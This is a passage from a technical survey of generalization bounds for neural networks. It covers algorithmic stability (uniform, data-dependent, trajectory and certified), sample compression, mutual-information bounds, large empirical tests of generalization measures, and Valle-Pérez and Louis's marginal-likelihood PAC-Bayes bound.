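Merging repeated inputs in a sample from the first situation, and giving each the average of its labels, does not change the least-norm interpolator. Bartlett and Long choose the labels in the second situation so that its samples have the same distribution as these merged samples. The learned predictors then have the same distribution in both situations. A bound that depends only on the predictor and the sample size must be large enough for the first situation, so it is also large in the second, where the excess error is tiny. Merging changes the number of examples, so the theorem needs the condition on how the bound changes with sample size.

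The theorem does not cover capacities of the form f(h, S), because the repeats can be identified from the original sample. It also does not contradict the positive result for low-norm interpolators, because that bound depends on the covariance of the inputs as well as on the predictor's norm.

### Choosing the class

Ebtekar and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if uniform convergence gave tight bounds on the generalization gap. A small gap is useful only if the training error is also small, and the theory does not identify which small class contains a function that fits the training data.

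Consider functions from {0, …, 18} to itself, with arithmetic modulo 19, and suppose the sample consists of the pairs (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11). The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit the sample, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first belongs to the class of functions a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has 361 members, so the finite-class bound is the same for both. As with the codewords for bit strings, the bound is valid for whichever class we fix in advance, and we need an assumption about the target to prefer one over the other.

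## Algorithm-dependent bounds: stability, sample compression and information

In the mirror examples, uniform convergence failed even after we discarded every hypothesis that training rarely returns. We can also use the algorithm by measuring how much its output depends on any single training example. Hypotheses it doesn't return then don't matter, however badly they generalize. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) mentions that for convex losses in d dimensions, some algorithms that minimize the training loss have a generalization gap √d times as large as that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A uniform bound for all minimizers has to cover these algorithms too, so it is far too large for SGD.

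### Stability and the expected gap

Let ℓ(h, z) be the loss of hypothesis h on example z, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm A is uniformly stable with parameter β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β

for every example z and any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example. If the loss only counts mistakes, it can change only by 0 or 1, so a deterministic algorithm has a β of 0 or 1. Stability analyses therefore use a continuous loss or average over the algorithm's random choices.

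The expected gap of a stable algorithm is at most β. To prove this, we draw one extra example z′ from D and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with its i-th example zᵢ replaced by z′. Since zᵢ and z′ have the same distribution, we can swap them, so the average loss of A(S) on zᵢ equals the average loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on z′. By stability, the latter is within β of the average loss of A(S) on z′, which is the expected true error. Averaging the loss of A(S) on zᵢ over i gives the training error, so |E[gap]| ≤ β.

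The proof compares two hypotheses on z′, one trained with z′ and one without it, so stability on unrelated inputs would not be enough. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, gives each input the label of the closest training example. Replacing one of m examples changes its answer on a random new input with probability at most 2/m. But if the labels are coin flips, the rule still makes no training errors and is wrong on new examples half the time, a gap of 50 percentage points.

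### From the average sample to most samples

A small expected gap doesn't rule out large gaps on individual samples, because positive and negative gaps can cancel out. McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound for most samples. Replacing one example changes the true error by at most β and the training error by at most β + 1/m, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ β + (2β + 1/m) √( m ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

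Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proved a bound of this form in 2002. It works well when β is about 1/m, but when β is about 1/√m it does not shrink as m grows.

Many useful algorithms are in the second situation. Suppose we minimize a convex loss plus a penalty (λ/2)|w|² on the weights. The stability parameter β is then of order 1/(λm), while the penalty can raise the loss by order λ. The two balance when λ and β are both about 1/√m.

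Feldman and Vondrák improved the bound for this case. In 2018 they showed that the squared gap averages at most 16β² + 2/m, and that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is below 8√((2β + 1/m) ln(8/δ)). A year later, Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, reached a bound of order

β ln(m) ln(m/δ) + √( ln(1/δ) / m ).

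When β is about 1/√m, this bound is larger than 1/√m only by logarithmic factors. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the table gives the bounds whose constants are known, in percentage points. The bound in the second row comes from applying Chebyshev's inequality to the average squared gap.

| Bound | How it scales with β and m | β = 1/m | β = 1/√m |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid, as in 2002 | β√m + 1/√m | 3.7 | 247 |
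| Average squared gap, 2018 | β + 1/√m | 6.3 | 19 |
| High-probability bound, 2018 | √(β + 1/m) | 31 | 256 |
| High-probability bound, 2019 | β ln² m + 1/√m | Unspecified constant | Unspecified constant |

Of the three numerical bounds, only the simple one from the average squared gap gives a useful value for β = 1/√m at this sample size. But it grows like 1/√δ, so it is poor at high confidence levels. The 2018 high-probability bound falls below 100 points only at about 420,000 examples.

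In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) replaced ln(m/δ) with ln(1/δ) and gave a shorter proof. They write the gap as an average of m terms, where each term depends strongly on one example and only weakly on the others. They then arrange the examples in blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and at each level average out the influence of the other examples in the same block. Each of the log₂ m levels adds at most an amount of order β ln(1/δ) to the gap, which produces the factor ln m.

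They also constructed terms for which their inequality is tight up to a logarithmic factor, which shows that the method can't do much better without using further properties of learning algorithms. The best possible bound is still unknown, because the construction doesn't prove that some stable algorithm has a gap this large. The known lower limit is that the average size of the gap can be about β + 1/√m.

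### Two runs of stochastic gradient descent

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded the stability of SGD by comparing two runs that start from the same weights and make the same random choices, but use samples that differ in one example. Their analysis of the convex case assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and has a slope of at most L, that its gradient changes by at most G per unit of distance, and that no step size αₜ exceeds 2/G.

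With probability 1 − 1/m, a step uses an example that both samples contain. A gradient step of this size on a convex function never moves two points further apart, so the distance between the runs does not grow. With probability 1/m, the step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most αₜL, which adds at most 2αₜL to the distance. After T steps the expected distance is at most (2L/m) Σ αₜ. The loss changes by at most L times the distance, so

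β ≤ (2L²/m) Σ αₜ.

For example, let L = 1, m = 10,000 and αₜ = 0.01. One pass through the data takes 10,000 steps and adds 0.02 to β. The expected gap is at most 2 percentage points after one pass and 20 after ten, and the bound is vacuous after fifty. For a fixed number of passes, a larger sample tightens the bound only if the step size also falls, because each pass takes more steps.

Smaller steps also slow training, so Hardt and colleagues choose a step size that balances stability against training loss. The excess loss is then of order DL/√m for any number of passes, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Earlier guarantees for SGD covered only a single pass. If we add a penalty (μ/2)|w|² to the loss, each step pulls the two runs together. With a small enough constant step size, β is at most 2L²/(μm) however long training lasts, where L now includes the slope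 of the penalty.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so even a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by up to 1 + αₜG. Hardt and colleagues deal with this by using step sizes of at most c/t. The runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, which happens within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/m. By the time the runs separate, the steps are usually small. Choosing the best t₀ gives

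β ≤ (1 + 1/(Gc)) / (m − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(Gc+1)) · T^(Gc/(Gc+1)).

With G = c = L = 1 and m = 10,000, the bound is 9 percentage points after ten passes and 28 after a hundred. If G is 10 instead of 1, the bound after ten passes is 411 points. The step sizes are also much smaller than usual, adding up to only about 2.3 between the first and the tenth pass.

Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks on image and text data, replacing one training example for the second network in each pair. Halving the step size typically halved the generalization gap. The distance between the two networks' weights rose and fell with the gap, but it grew much more slowly than the theory allows. On ImageNet, the distance grew faster when the replaced example came at the start of each pass than when it came at the end.

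They also showed that dropout and weight decay improve their stability bounds. They left open whether momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, preserves stability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) argues that it does.

### Stability that depends on the data

Uniform stability takes the worst case over all samples, including those with random labels, so β is the same for true and random labels. The small Inception network from the random-label experiments had a gap of 90 percentage points with random labels. If that gap is typical, β is at least 0.9 for this training procedure, and the bound can't explain the gap of 14 points with true labels. A stability bound that grows with the number of steps can be small only for runs too short to fit random labels.

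Uniform stability also fails on the linear classifier with its mirror sample. Reversing the noise in a training example gives an input that the trained classifier gets wrong, but would almost certainly get right if that example had been replaced before training. Replacing one example can therefore change the loss by 1, so β is 1, although the classifier's true error is about 0.004%. Such an input has almost no chance of being drawn from D, so averaging the change in loss over D avoids the problem.

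Ilja Kuzborskij and Christoph Lampert analysed SGD in this way in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). They average over samples and over the replacement example, both drawn from D. The proof that the expected gap is at most β still holds, because it only needs this average. But Feldman and Vondrák point out that this kind of stability gives no high-probability bound.

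In a single pass, the two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, and with a convex loss they don't move further apart afterwards. The expected distance is then at most 2/m times the expected sum of each step size multiplied by the length of its gradient. Hardt and colleagues replaced every gradient length by its maximum, L. Kuzborskij and Lampert instead show that the expected sum is at most

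2√( Σ αₜ · ( R(w₁) − R* + ½Gσ² Σ αₜ² ) ) + σ Σ αₜ,

where R(w₁) is the true loss of the starting weights, R* is the lowest possible loss, and σ measures how much gradients vary between examples. A better starting point therefore gives a smaller bound. The labels also matter, because noisy labels make gradients vary more. In the earlier example with L = G = 1, suppose that R(w₁) − R* = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. The sum is then at most 24 instead of 100, and the bound after one pass falls from 2 percentage points to 0.5.

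The analysis assumes that each gradient is computed on a fresh draw from D. This is true only the first time SGD uses an example, because after that the weights depend on the example. The result therefore covers only one pass through the data. Networks that memorize random labels train for many passes, so the result doesn't cover the runs for which we most need a bound that separates true labels from random ones.

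### Sample compression

The output of some algorithms depends on only a few of their training examples. A support vector machine, for instance, returns the same boundary when retrained on only its support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth used this property to prove a generalization bound in 1986.

Suppose a fixed rule can reconstruct the learned hypothesis from k of the m examples. Each set of k examples determines one hypothesis, and the other m − k examples play no part in it. For that hypothesis, the other examples are a test set. There are C(m, k) ways to choose the k examples, so we take a union bound over all of them and over the possible values of k. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that we can reconstruct in this way and that fits the sample has

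ε(h) ≤ ( ln C(m, k) + ln(m/δ) ) / (m − k).

For the rule "rain if the pressure is below a", we can set a just above the highest pressure recorded on a rainy day. One recorded day then determines the rule, so k = 1. With 10,000 days and δ = 0.05, a rule that fits the sample has a true error of at most 0.2%. A support vector machine that fits 10,000 examples with 300 support vectors has a true error of at most 14%, regardless of how many inputs each example has.

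Sample compression bounds differ from bounds based on compressing a network's weights, which depend on the number of bits needed to store the network using a code fixed before training. A sample compression bound instead depends on the number of ways to choose the training examples, and the reconstruction rule can produce weights with any number of digits. For example, the pressure threshold may need infinitely many digits even though it comes from a single day. Conversely, a network stored in a very short file may depend on every image it trained on.

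### What the output reveals about the sample

Mutual information also measures dependence on the sample, but it considers all the examples together. Let Q_S be the distribution of the algorithm's output given the sample S, and let P be the average of Q_S over samples. The mutual information between sample and output is

I(S; h) = E_S[ KL(Q_S‖P) ].

It is zero if the output is independent of the sample. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for a loss between 0 and 1,

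|E[gap]| ≤ √( I(S; h) / 2m ).

The proof uses the change-of-measure inequality from PAC-Bayes theory, with λ · gap(h) in place of φ(h). For a fixed hypothesis, Hoeffding's lemma shows that the average of e^(λ·gap) over samples is at most e^(λ²/8m). Averaging the change-of-measure inequality over samples then gives λ · E[gap] ≤ I(S; h) + λ²/8m, and choosing the best λ gives the bound. The same argument with −gap bounds E[gap] from below. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives both PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds from one inequality of Tong Zhang's. The main difference from PAC-Bayes is that P here is the algorithm's output distribution averaged over samples, which we can't calculate without knowing D.

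In the bit-string problem, we can calculate the mutual information for the unbiased learner, which picks a random function that fits the 64 labelled strings. The target is fixed, so the output gives information only about which strings were in the sample. A typical output is right on 96 of the 128 strings, and the sample could be any 64 of those. The output therefore reduces the number of possible samples from C(128, 64) to about C(96, 64). Averaged over outputs, the mutual information is about 27.6, so the bound on the expected gap is √(27.6/128), or 46 percentage points. The actual gap averages 25 points, and a uniform bound for this class can't be below 50 points.

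A uniform bound depends on which functions the algorithm could return, while mutual information depends on how the output changes with the data. If an algorithm always returns the same function, the mutual information between its output and the data is zero, even if we describe its class as all 2¹²⁸ functions. But a single real-valued weight can encode an entire sample in its digits, so the mutual information can be infinite even for an algorithm that generalizes well.

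Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou avoided infinite values in 2020 by using pairs of examples, as in the proof of the VC bound. Draw m pairs from D and flip a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the sample. The conditional mutual information, CMI, measures how much the output reveals about the coin flips to someone who knows all 2m examples. There are only m flips, so CMI is at most m ln 2. For a loss between 0 and 1,

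|E[gap]| ≤ √( 2 · CMI / m ).

If a network has memorized its sample so thoroughly that we can identify every training example, CMI reaches its maximum and the bound is 118 percentage points. For a bound of 10 points, the output can reveal at most 0.005 nats per example, less than 1% of the maximum.

### The networks that training visits

The bounds so far concern only the final output of training. We may also want a guarantee for every network visited during training, for example because we haven't decided when to stop. The set W_S of these networks depends on the sample S, so an ordinary uniform bound does not apply. In the template of Leroux and colleagues, the largest gap in W_S depends on the complexity of the set plus a term for how strongly the set depends on S.

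Benjamin Dupuis and colleagues derived bounds of this kind in 2024 by applying PAC-Bayes theory to sets instead of single hypotheses. The prior P is a distribution over sets of networks, fixed before seeing the data, and the posterior Q_S is the distribution of the set that training visits. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any λ chosen in advance, the largest gap in W_S, averaged over Q_S, is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

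E[ 2R̂_S(W_S) ] + ( KL(Q_S‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + 9λ/8m,

where R̂_S is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. If the set is fixed, the divergence is zero and we get a Rademacher bound. If every set contains just one network, the complexity is zero and we get a PAC-Bayes bound.

The complexity term 2R̂_S is small for a training run. By Massart's lemma, it is at most 3.7 percentage points for 5,000 visited networks and 50,000 examples. The divergence is harder to control. Some versions replace it with the total mutual information I, the logarithm of the largest factor by which knowing the sample can change the probability of any outcome. With m examples, this adds a term of up to 3√(I/(2m)), so keeping the term below 10 percentage points with 50,000 examples requires I to be below about 111. Leroux and colleagues write that no usable bound on I is known for the optimizers used in practice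 on deep networks.

Much of the research has nevertheless gone into the complexity term. Rayna Andreeva and colleagues proposed two measures in 2024 that take into account how the visited networks are arranged:

- The α-weighted lifetime sum connects the networks with the shortest possible tree, raises the length of each edge to the power α, and adds up the results. Networks that are close together contribute little.
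- Positive magnitude estimates how many distinct networks there are at a chosen scale s. Two networks at distance d count as 2/(1 + e^(−sd)), which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart.

Both measures enter the bounds through a logarithm. They can give a smaller value than a count of the visited networks, but the term from that count is already small for a run of a few thousand steps.

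### Trajectory stability

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replaced the information term with a stability condition for the whole set. Suppose we change J training examples and train again with the same random choices. For any network from the first run, the second run must contain one whose loss on every example differs by at most Jβ, on average over the random choices. If J divides m, then

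E[ largest gap in W ] ≤ 2E[ R̂_J(W) ] + 2Jβ,

where R̂_J is the Rademacher complexity on J fresh examples. With J = 1 and a single final network, the bound is 2β, twice the usual stability bound. With J = m and a fixed set, β is zero and the Rademacher bound remains. Values in between trade complexity against stability. The best choice makes the bound shrink like β^(1/3), or m^(−1/3) if β is about 1/m. This is slower than the usual 1/√m, and the guarantee holds only on average over samples.

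Adding up the stability parameters of all the steps gives trajectory stability. For convex losses, Tuci and colleagues obtain a β of order T²/m, which is 5 for 500 steps and 50,000 examples, so they estimated β from experiments instead. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a graph network on digits converted to graphs, continued training for 500 steps on new data, and repeated this with 50 examples replaced. The table shows the largest measured gap and the estimated bound in percentage points.

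| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Largest gap | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 10.2 | 104.4 |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 12.8 | 105.2 |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 7.2 | 68.5 |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 6.4 | 68.7 |
| Graph network | 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 5.5 | 75.6 |
| Graph network | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 5.2 | 75.8 |
| Graph network | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 4.6 | 47.8 |
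| Graph network | 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 4.8 | 48.6 |

For both models, the lower learning rate gave smaller gaps and smaller bounds. The bounds are looser than necessary because Tuci and colleagues chose J with a formula in which the exponent of ln T has the wrong sign. Minimizing their expression correctly would reduce the estimates to between about 35 and 72 points.

These figures are not guarantees, because the definition requires the largest change in loss on any example, and the experiment averaged the change over about 500 examples. With a loss that only counts mistakes, if the two runs disagree on just one of these examples, the largest change is 1 but the average change is only about 0.002.

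### Certified stability

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) computes stability bounds that hold for every possible replacement of up to k training examples. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, runs the training procedure with an interval for each weight instead of a single number. At every step, the interval contains all values the weight could have after such a replacement. After training, the method calculates an interval for the loss on each test example. The width of this interval limits how much the loss can change.

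This certifies stability only near one sample, while the expected gap depends on all samples. To connect the two, let U_k be a certified bound on the stability of every sample that differs from S in at most k examples, and define

B = max over k of U_k e^(−bk),

where b is a positive number chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap is then at most

B · exp( b√(m ln(1/δ)/2) + mb²/8 ).

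The proof defines a smoothed version of stability whose logarithm changes by at most b when one example changes. McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far its value on the observed sample can fall below its average, and B is an upper bound on the observed value. With b = 1/√m and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9 for every sample size. Stability must hold after many replacements, because the discount e^(−bk) is still about 0.37 at k = √m, which is about 22 replacements for 500 training examples.

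Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on small networks. Some separated odd from even MNIST digits, and others used features from a fixed ResNet-18 to separate animals from vehicles in ImageNet pictures. They also trained small classifiers to detect hate speech from the internal representations of three language models (Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B). These classifiers had one hidden layer of 16 units and trained on 500 examples for 100 steps. The language models stayed fixed, so the bounds cover only the added classifiers. Computing the loss intervals for 100 values of k took about two seconds.

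They report that their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier stability bounds that are also guaranteed to hold. On a two-dimensional toy problem, numerical estimates of Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound repeatedly fell below the true gap, so those estimates were not valid bounds. Their certified bounds loosened with more layers because the intervals widen as they pass through the network.

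Limiting the size of each gradient (clipping) tightened the bounds. In the language-model experiments, the limit was usually 0.1 and the learning rate was 0.05, so no weight could move by more than 0.5 in 100 steps. Generalization is much easier to guarantee for such a short, restricted training run than for the training of a whole network.

The language-model experiments also used 500 held-out examples to estimate the average width of the loss intervals. A test-set bound computed from those examples would exceed a trained classifier's measured error rate by only 5.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That bound would apply to one trained classifier, while the certified bound limits the average gap in cross-entropy loss over all samples the procedure might train on.

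## How the categories compare on trained networks

A bound can be valid and below 100% and still be no help in predicting which of two networks will generalize better. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore judge bounds on seven criteria:

1. Data complexity: the bound should be higher for data on which networks make more mistakes. It should be higher for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, and higher still if some labels are corrupted.
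2. Sample size: as the sample grows, the bound should fall at the same rate as the true error.
3. Architecture: the bound should track differences between architectures, and it should hardly change when extra parameters hardly change the error.
4. Optimizer: the bound should track the effects of the optimization algorithm, batch size, learning rate and regularization.
5. Tightness: the bound should be non-vacuous and close to the true error.
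6. Computability: we should be able to calculate the bound efficiently.
7. Rigour: a theorem should guarantee the bound under assumptions that hold where we use it.

How much each criterion matters depends on what the bound is used for. Someone choosing between architectures needs a bound that meets the third criterion and may not need a proof, while someone deciding whether to collect more data needs one that meets the second.

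### Two large tests of generalization measures

A formula can meet the first four criteria without being a bound. Researchers call any quantity meant to predict generalization a "generalization measure", whether or not a theorem supports it.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks with different hyperparameters (settings such as depth, learning rate and dropout) and calculated more than 40 measures. They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs where the network with the higher measure has the larger generalization gap, minus the share where it has the smaller gap. They also tested whether each measure was still related to the gap after accounting for hyperparameters that could affect both.

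The best measure was a version of sharpness, based on how much the loss rises under the most damaging weight change of a given size. No theorem explained its success. Many norm-based measures did worse than chance when dropout, learning rate or optimizer varied, because networks with larger norms often had smaller generalization gaps.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) objects to averaging correlations across hyperparameters. Suppose a measure orders every pair of networks correctly when any of nine hyperparameters varies, and every pair wrongly when the tenth does. Its average correlation is high, at 0.8, but if the tenth hyperparameter is depth, the measure cannot be the right explanation of generalization, because it gets the effect of depth backwards.

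They therefore tested 24 measures in many environments, such as pairs of networks that differ only in depth, and looked at the worst results as well as the average. They also varied the dataset and the sample size. Across 1.6 million ranking evaluations, each measure was always wrong in at least one environment. Gastpar and colleagues later proved that some failures are unavoidable for measures of this kind.

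Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. No measure reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures predicted them in a large share of environments. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed, though Jiang and colleagues had found them misleading for this and other changes.

### The verdicts of 2020

Valle-Pérez and Louis drew on these two studies and the rest of the literature to judge each type of bound. In the table, "yes" means there was strong evidence that a type meets most important aspects of a criterion, "no" means there was strong evidence that it does not, and "open" means the evidence was mixed or missing. They present these ratings as an informal aid. An asterisk marks entries that later work has changed or put in doubt.

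| Type of bound | Data | Sample size | Architecture | Optimizer | Tightness | Computability | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rademacher complexity | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norms and margins | Yes* | Open | Open | Open* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tangent kernel | Yes | Open | No | Open | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity to weight changes | Yes* | Yes* | Open | Yes* | Open* | Open | Open* |
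| Stability | Yes | Open | Open | No | Open | Yes | Open* |
| Marginal likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Open | Open |

The sensitivity row covers sharpness measures and PAC-Bayes bounds that add noise to the weights. The last row is their own bound.

The VC and Rademacher rows are identical because Rademacher complexity uses the sample's inputs but ignores their labels. The tangent-kernel bound fails on architecture because it grows with depth, although its small dependence on width matches practice. The stability row has a "no" for optimizers because most stability bounds grow with training time, while longer training often leaves the true error unchanged or reduces it.

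The sample-size entry for norms and margins is open because two findings conflict. Nagarajan and Kolter found that several published bounds increased with the sample size, but Dziugaite and colleagues found that other norm-based measures tracked the effect of sample size on generalization well. No bound based on those measures existed in 2020.

### What later work changed

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, retested many measures to see whether they stay stable under small changes in training that hardly affect the test error. The ranking tests could not show this because they depend only on the order of a measure's values. A measure can pass a ranking test even if it changes a millionfold when the error changes by a tenth of a percentage point.

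One of their examples is the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and combines the results over all paths. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With momentum SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 for small samples and fell as the sample grew. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it back above 100,000. The test error changed little across these runs. The same change in Adam's learning rate also reversed the path norm's response to corrupted labels.

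The PAC-Bayes measures were less erratic, but they often did not reflect differences in the data. One of the best had almost the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and fell at almost the same rate on all three as the sample grew. As label corruption increased, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 with Adam and stayed between 12 and 13 with SGD, so the optimizer affected its value far more than the corruption did. These results weaken the "yes" entries for norms and sensitivity.

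They also proved that we can inflate the weights without changing the network's behaviour. In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves every output the same. For these networks, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces exactly the same functions as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable schedule of weight decay. At every step, the weights in the second run grow by a constant factor relative to those in the first. If that factor is 1.0005, they are about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps, and any measure that depends on their overall size changes too.

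Zhang and Louis split the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues into the training error of the quantized network and a divergence term. The training error was large and rose towards the network's test error as the sample grew, while the divergence stayed nearly flat and hardly differed between MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because it includes a large training error. The bound is still correct, and the large training error is expected because a network with a short description can't fit an ever larger sample perfectly. But the bound describes the compressed network and doesn't explain how the original network can fit all its training data and still generalize.

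Other work has improved some of these results. PAC-Bayes bounds with priors learned from part of the data have come within a percentage point of the test error on MNIST, although much of that tightness comes from the data held out from learning the prior. Certified stability bounds now hold for small networks without assumptions that fail in practice. The bound of Viallard and colleagues can use the measures from the two large tests, but it applies to a posterior that may not resemble what ordinary training produces.

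### Do more assumptions give better bounds?

Valle-Pérez and Louis conclude that bounds that rest on more assumptions perform better. Their table supports part of this conclusion. The two uniform bounds meet none of the first five criteria, while every algorithm-dependent type meets at least one.

There is no steady improvement beyond that. Uniform stability bounds assume more about the algorithm than general margin bounds do, but they have the same value for true and random labels, so they fail the first criterion. The table also has no row for general non-uniform bounds, which include some of the most informative recent results. For example, the bounds for prompts and fine-tuned language models are of this type, and they assume nothing about the training algorithm.

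Some bounds have also been tested more than others. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested their own bound in over 1,000 experiments designed around their criteria. Many "open" entries for other bounds mean only that nobody had run the relevant experiment.

Assumptions about the data can help more than assumptions about the algorithm. In 2020, Blake Bordelon and colleagues used the tangent kernel and facts about the data distribution to predict the error of a wide network on MNIST very closely. But they estimated those facts from a sample larger than the training set, and they predicted only the average error, with no guarantee for a particular sample.

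### The marginal-likelihood bound

Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound uses both the data and the bias of the architecture. Let P(h) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function h, and let C(S) be the set of functions that fit the sample S. P(C(S)) is the probability that a network with random weights gets every training example right. Bayesian statisticians call this probability the marginal likelihood, or evidence.

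The learning algorithm draws a function from the Bayesian posterior, which discards the functions outside C(S) and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

Q(h) = P(h) / P(C(S)) for every h in C(S).

With probability at least 1 − δ over samples, and then with probability at least 1 − γ over the draw of h from Q,

−ln(1 − ε(h)) < ( ln(1/P(C(S))) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (m − 1).

Suppose one random network in 1,024 gets all 64 sampled strings right in the bit-string problem, so that P(C(S)) = 2⁻¹⁰. With δ = γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is (6.9 + 4.2 + 3.0 + 3.0)/63, or 0.27, so the error is below 24%. For the unbiased learner, P(C(S)) is 2⁻⁶⁴ and the bound is 58%, which is vacuous. The bound falls below 50% only if at least about one in 2⁴⁸ random networks fits the sample.

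If the labels are noiseless, C(S) contains the target, so P(C(S)) is at least the target's probability. If random networks often compute simple functions, the bound is therefore small whenever the target is simple. If the labels are random, C(S) usually contains only functions that random networks rarely compute, so the bound is large.

The original proof uses a lemma of McAllester's that turns a statement that holds for each function on most samples into one that holds, on most samples, for most functions. A more direct proof needs only Markov's inequality. Let X(h, S) be (1 − ε(h))^(−m) if h fits S, and zero otherwise. A function with error ε(h) fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε(h))^m, so for every h the mean of X(h, S) over samples is at most 1. The average of X(h, S) over functions drawn from P therefore also has a mean of at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it is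 at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

Only functions in C(S) contribute to the average. Dividing this average by P(C(S)) gives the average of X under the posterior, which is at most 1/(δP(C(S))). By Markov's inequality again, a function drawn from the posterior has X above 1/(γδP(C(S))) with probability at most γ. Taking logarithms and dividing by m gives the theorem without the ln m term and with m in place of m − 1. In the example, this lowers the bound from 24% to 18%.

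The proof uses the assumption about the algorithm when it divides by P(C(S)). C(S) may contain functions with large errors, and a different algorithm could return one of them every time. Because the theorem covers a single posterior and assumes zero training error, Nagarajan and Kolter's results on two-sided uniform bounds do not apply to it.

### Why functions give smaller divergences than weights

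The term ln(1/P(C(S))) is the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior over functions. Most PAC-Bayes bounds for networks use distributions over weights instead. Let P_w and Q_w be a prior and a posterior over weights, and let P and Q be the distributions over functions that they produce. The chain rule for the divergence gives

KL(Q_w‖P_w) = KL(Q‖P) + E_Q[ KL( Q_w(·|h) ‖ P_w(·|h) ) ].

The last term compares how the two distributions spread their probability over the weight settings that compute the same function h. It can't be negative, so the divergence over functions is never larger than the divergence over weights.

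A divergence measured over weights can be much larger than one measured over functions. A hidden layer with 512 units has 512! orderings, and reordering the units along with their weights doesn't change the function. If the prior treats all units alike, a posterior concentrated near one ordering has a divergence about ln(512!), or 2,700, larger than a posterior spread evenly over all of them. With 50,000 examples, this adds about five percentage points to a realizable bound, although both posteriors produce the same functions. However, the divergence between two Gaussians over weights is easy to calculate, whereas a distribution over functions has no simple formula.

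### Power-law learning curves

Valle-Pérez and Louis also prove that their bound is nearly as small as possible for large samples if the learning curve is a power law. Suppose the learner has seen i examples, and let eᵢ be the probability that a function drawn from the posterior mislabels the next one. That example multiplies P(C(S)) by 1 − eᵢ, so after m examples

ln(1/P(C(S))) = −ln(1 − e₀) − ln(1 − e₁) − … − ln(1 − e_{m−1}).

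When the errors are small, each term is close to eᵢ, and the average of eᵢ over samples is the expected true error after i examples. The main term of the bound is therefore roughly the average height of the learning curve up to sample size m.

If the error falls as m^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, this average is 1/(1 − α) times the current error. For α = 0.5 the bound is about twice the error, and for α = 0.8 about five times. Since a valid bound on the expected error can't be smaller than that error, no other bound can be tighter than this one by more than a constant factor.

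The theorem requires eᵢ to stay below some fixed number less than 1. The exact factor 1/(1 − α) also requires the variance of eᵢ to become small compared with its mean, and otherwise the constant is unknown.

The result does not extend to every learning curve. In the earlier example with two functions that disagree on a fixed share of the inputs, the expected error falls exponentially. But the sum of past errors approaches a constant, so the bound shrinks no faster than 1/m and soon becomes far larger than the error.

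### Tests on 19 architectures

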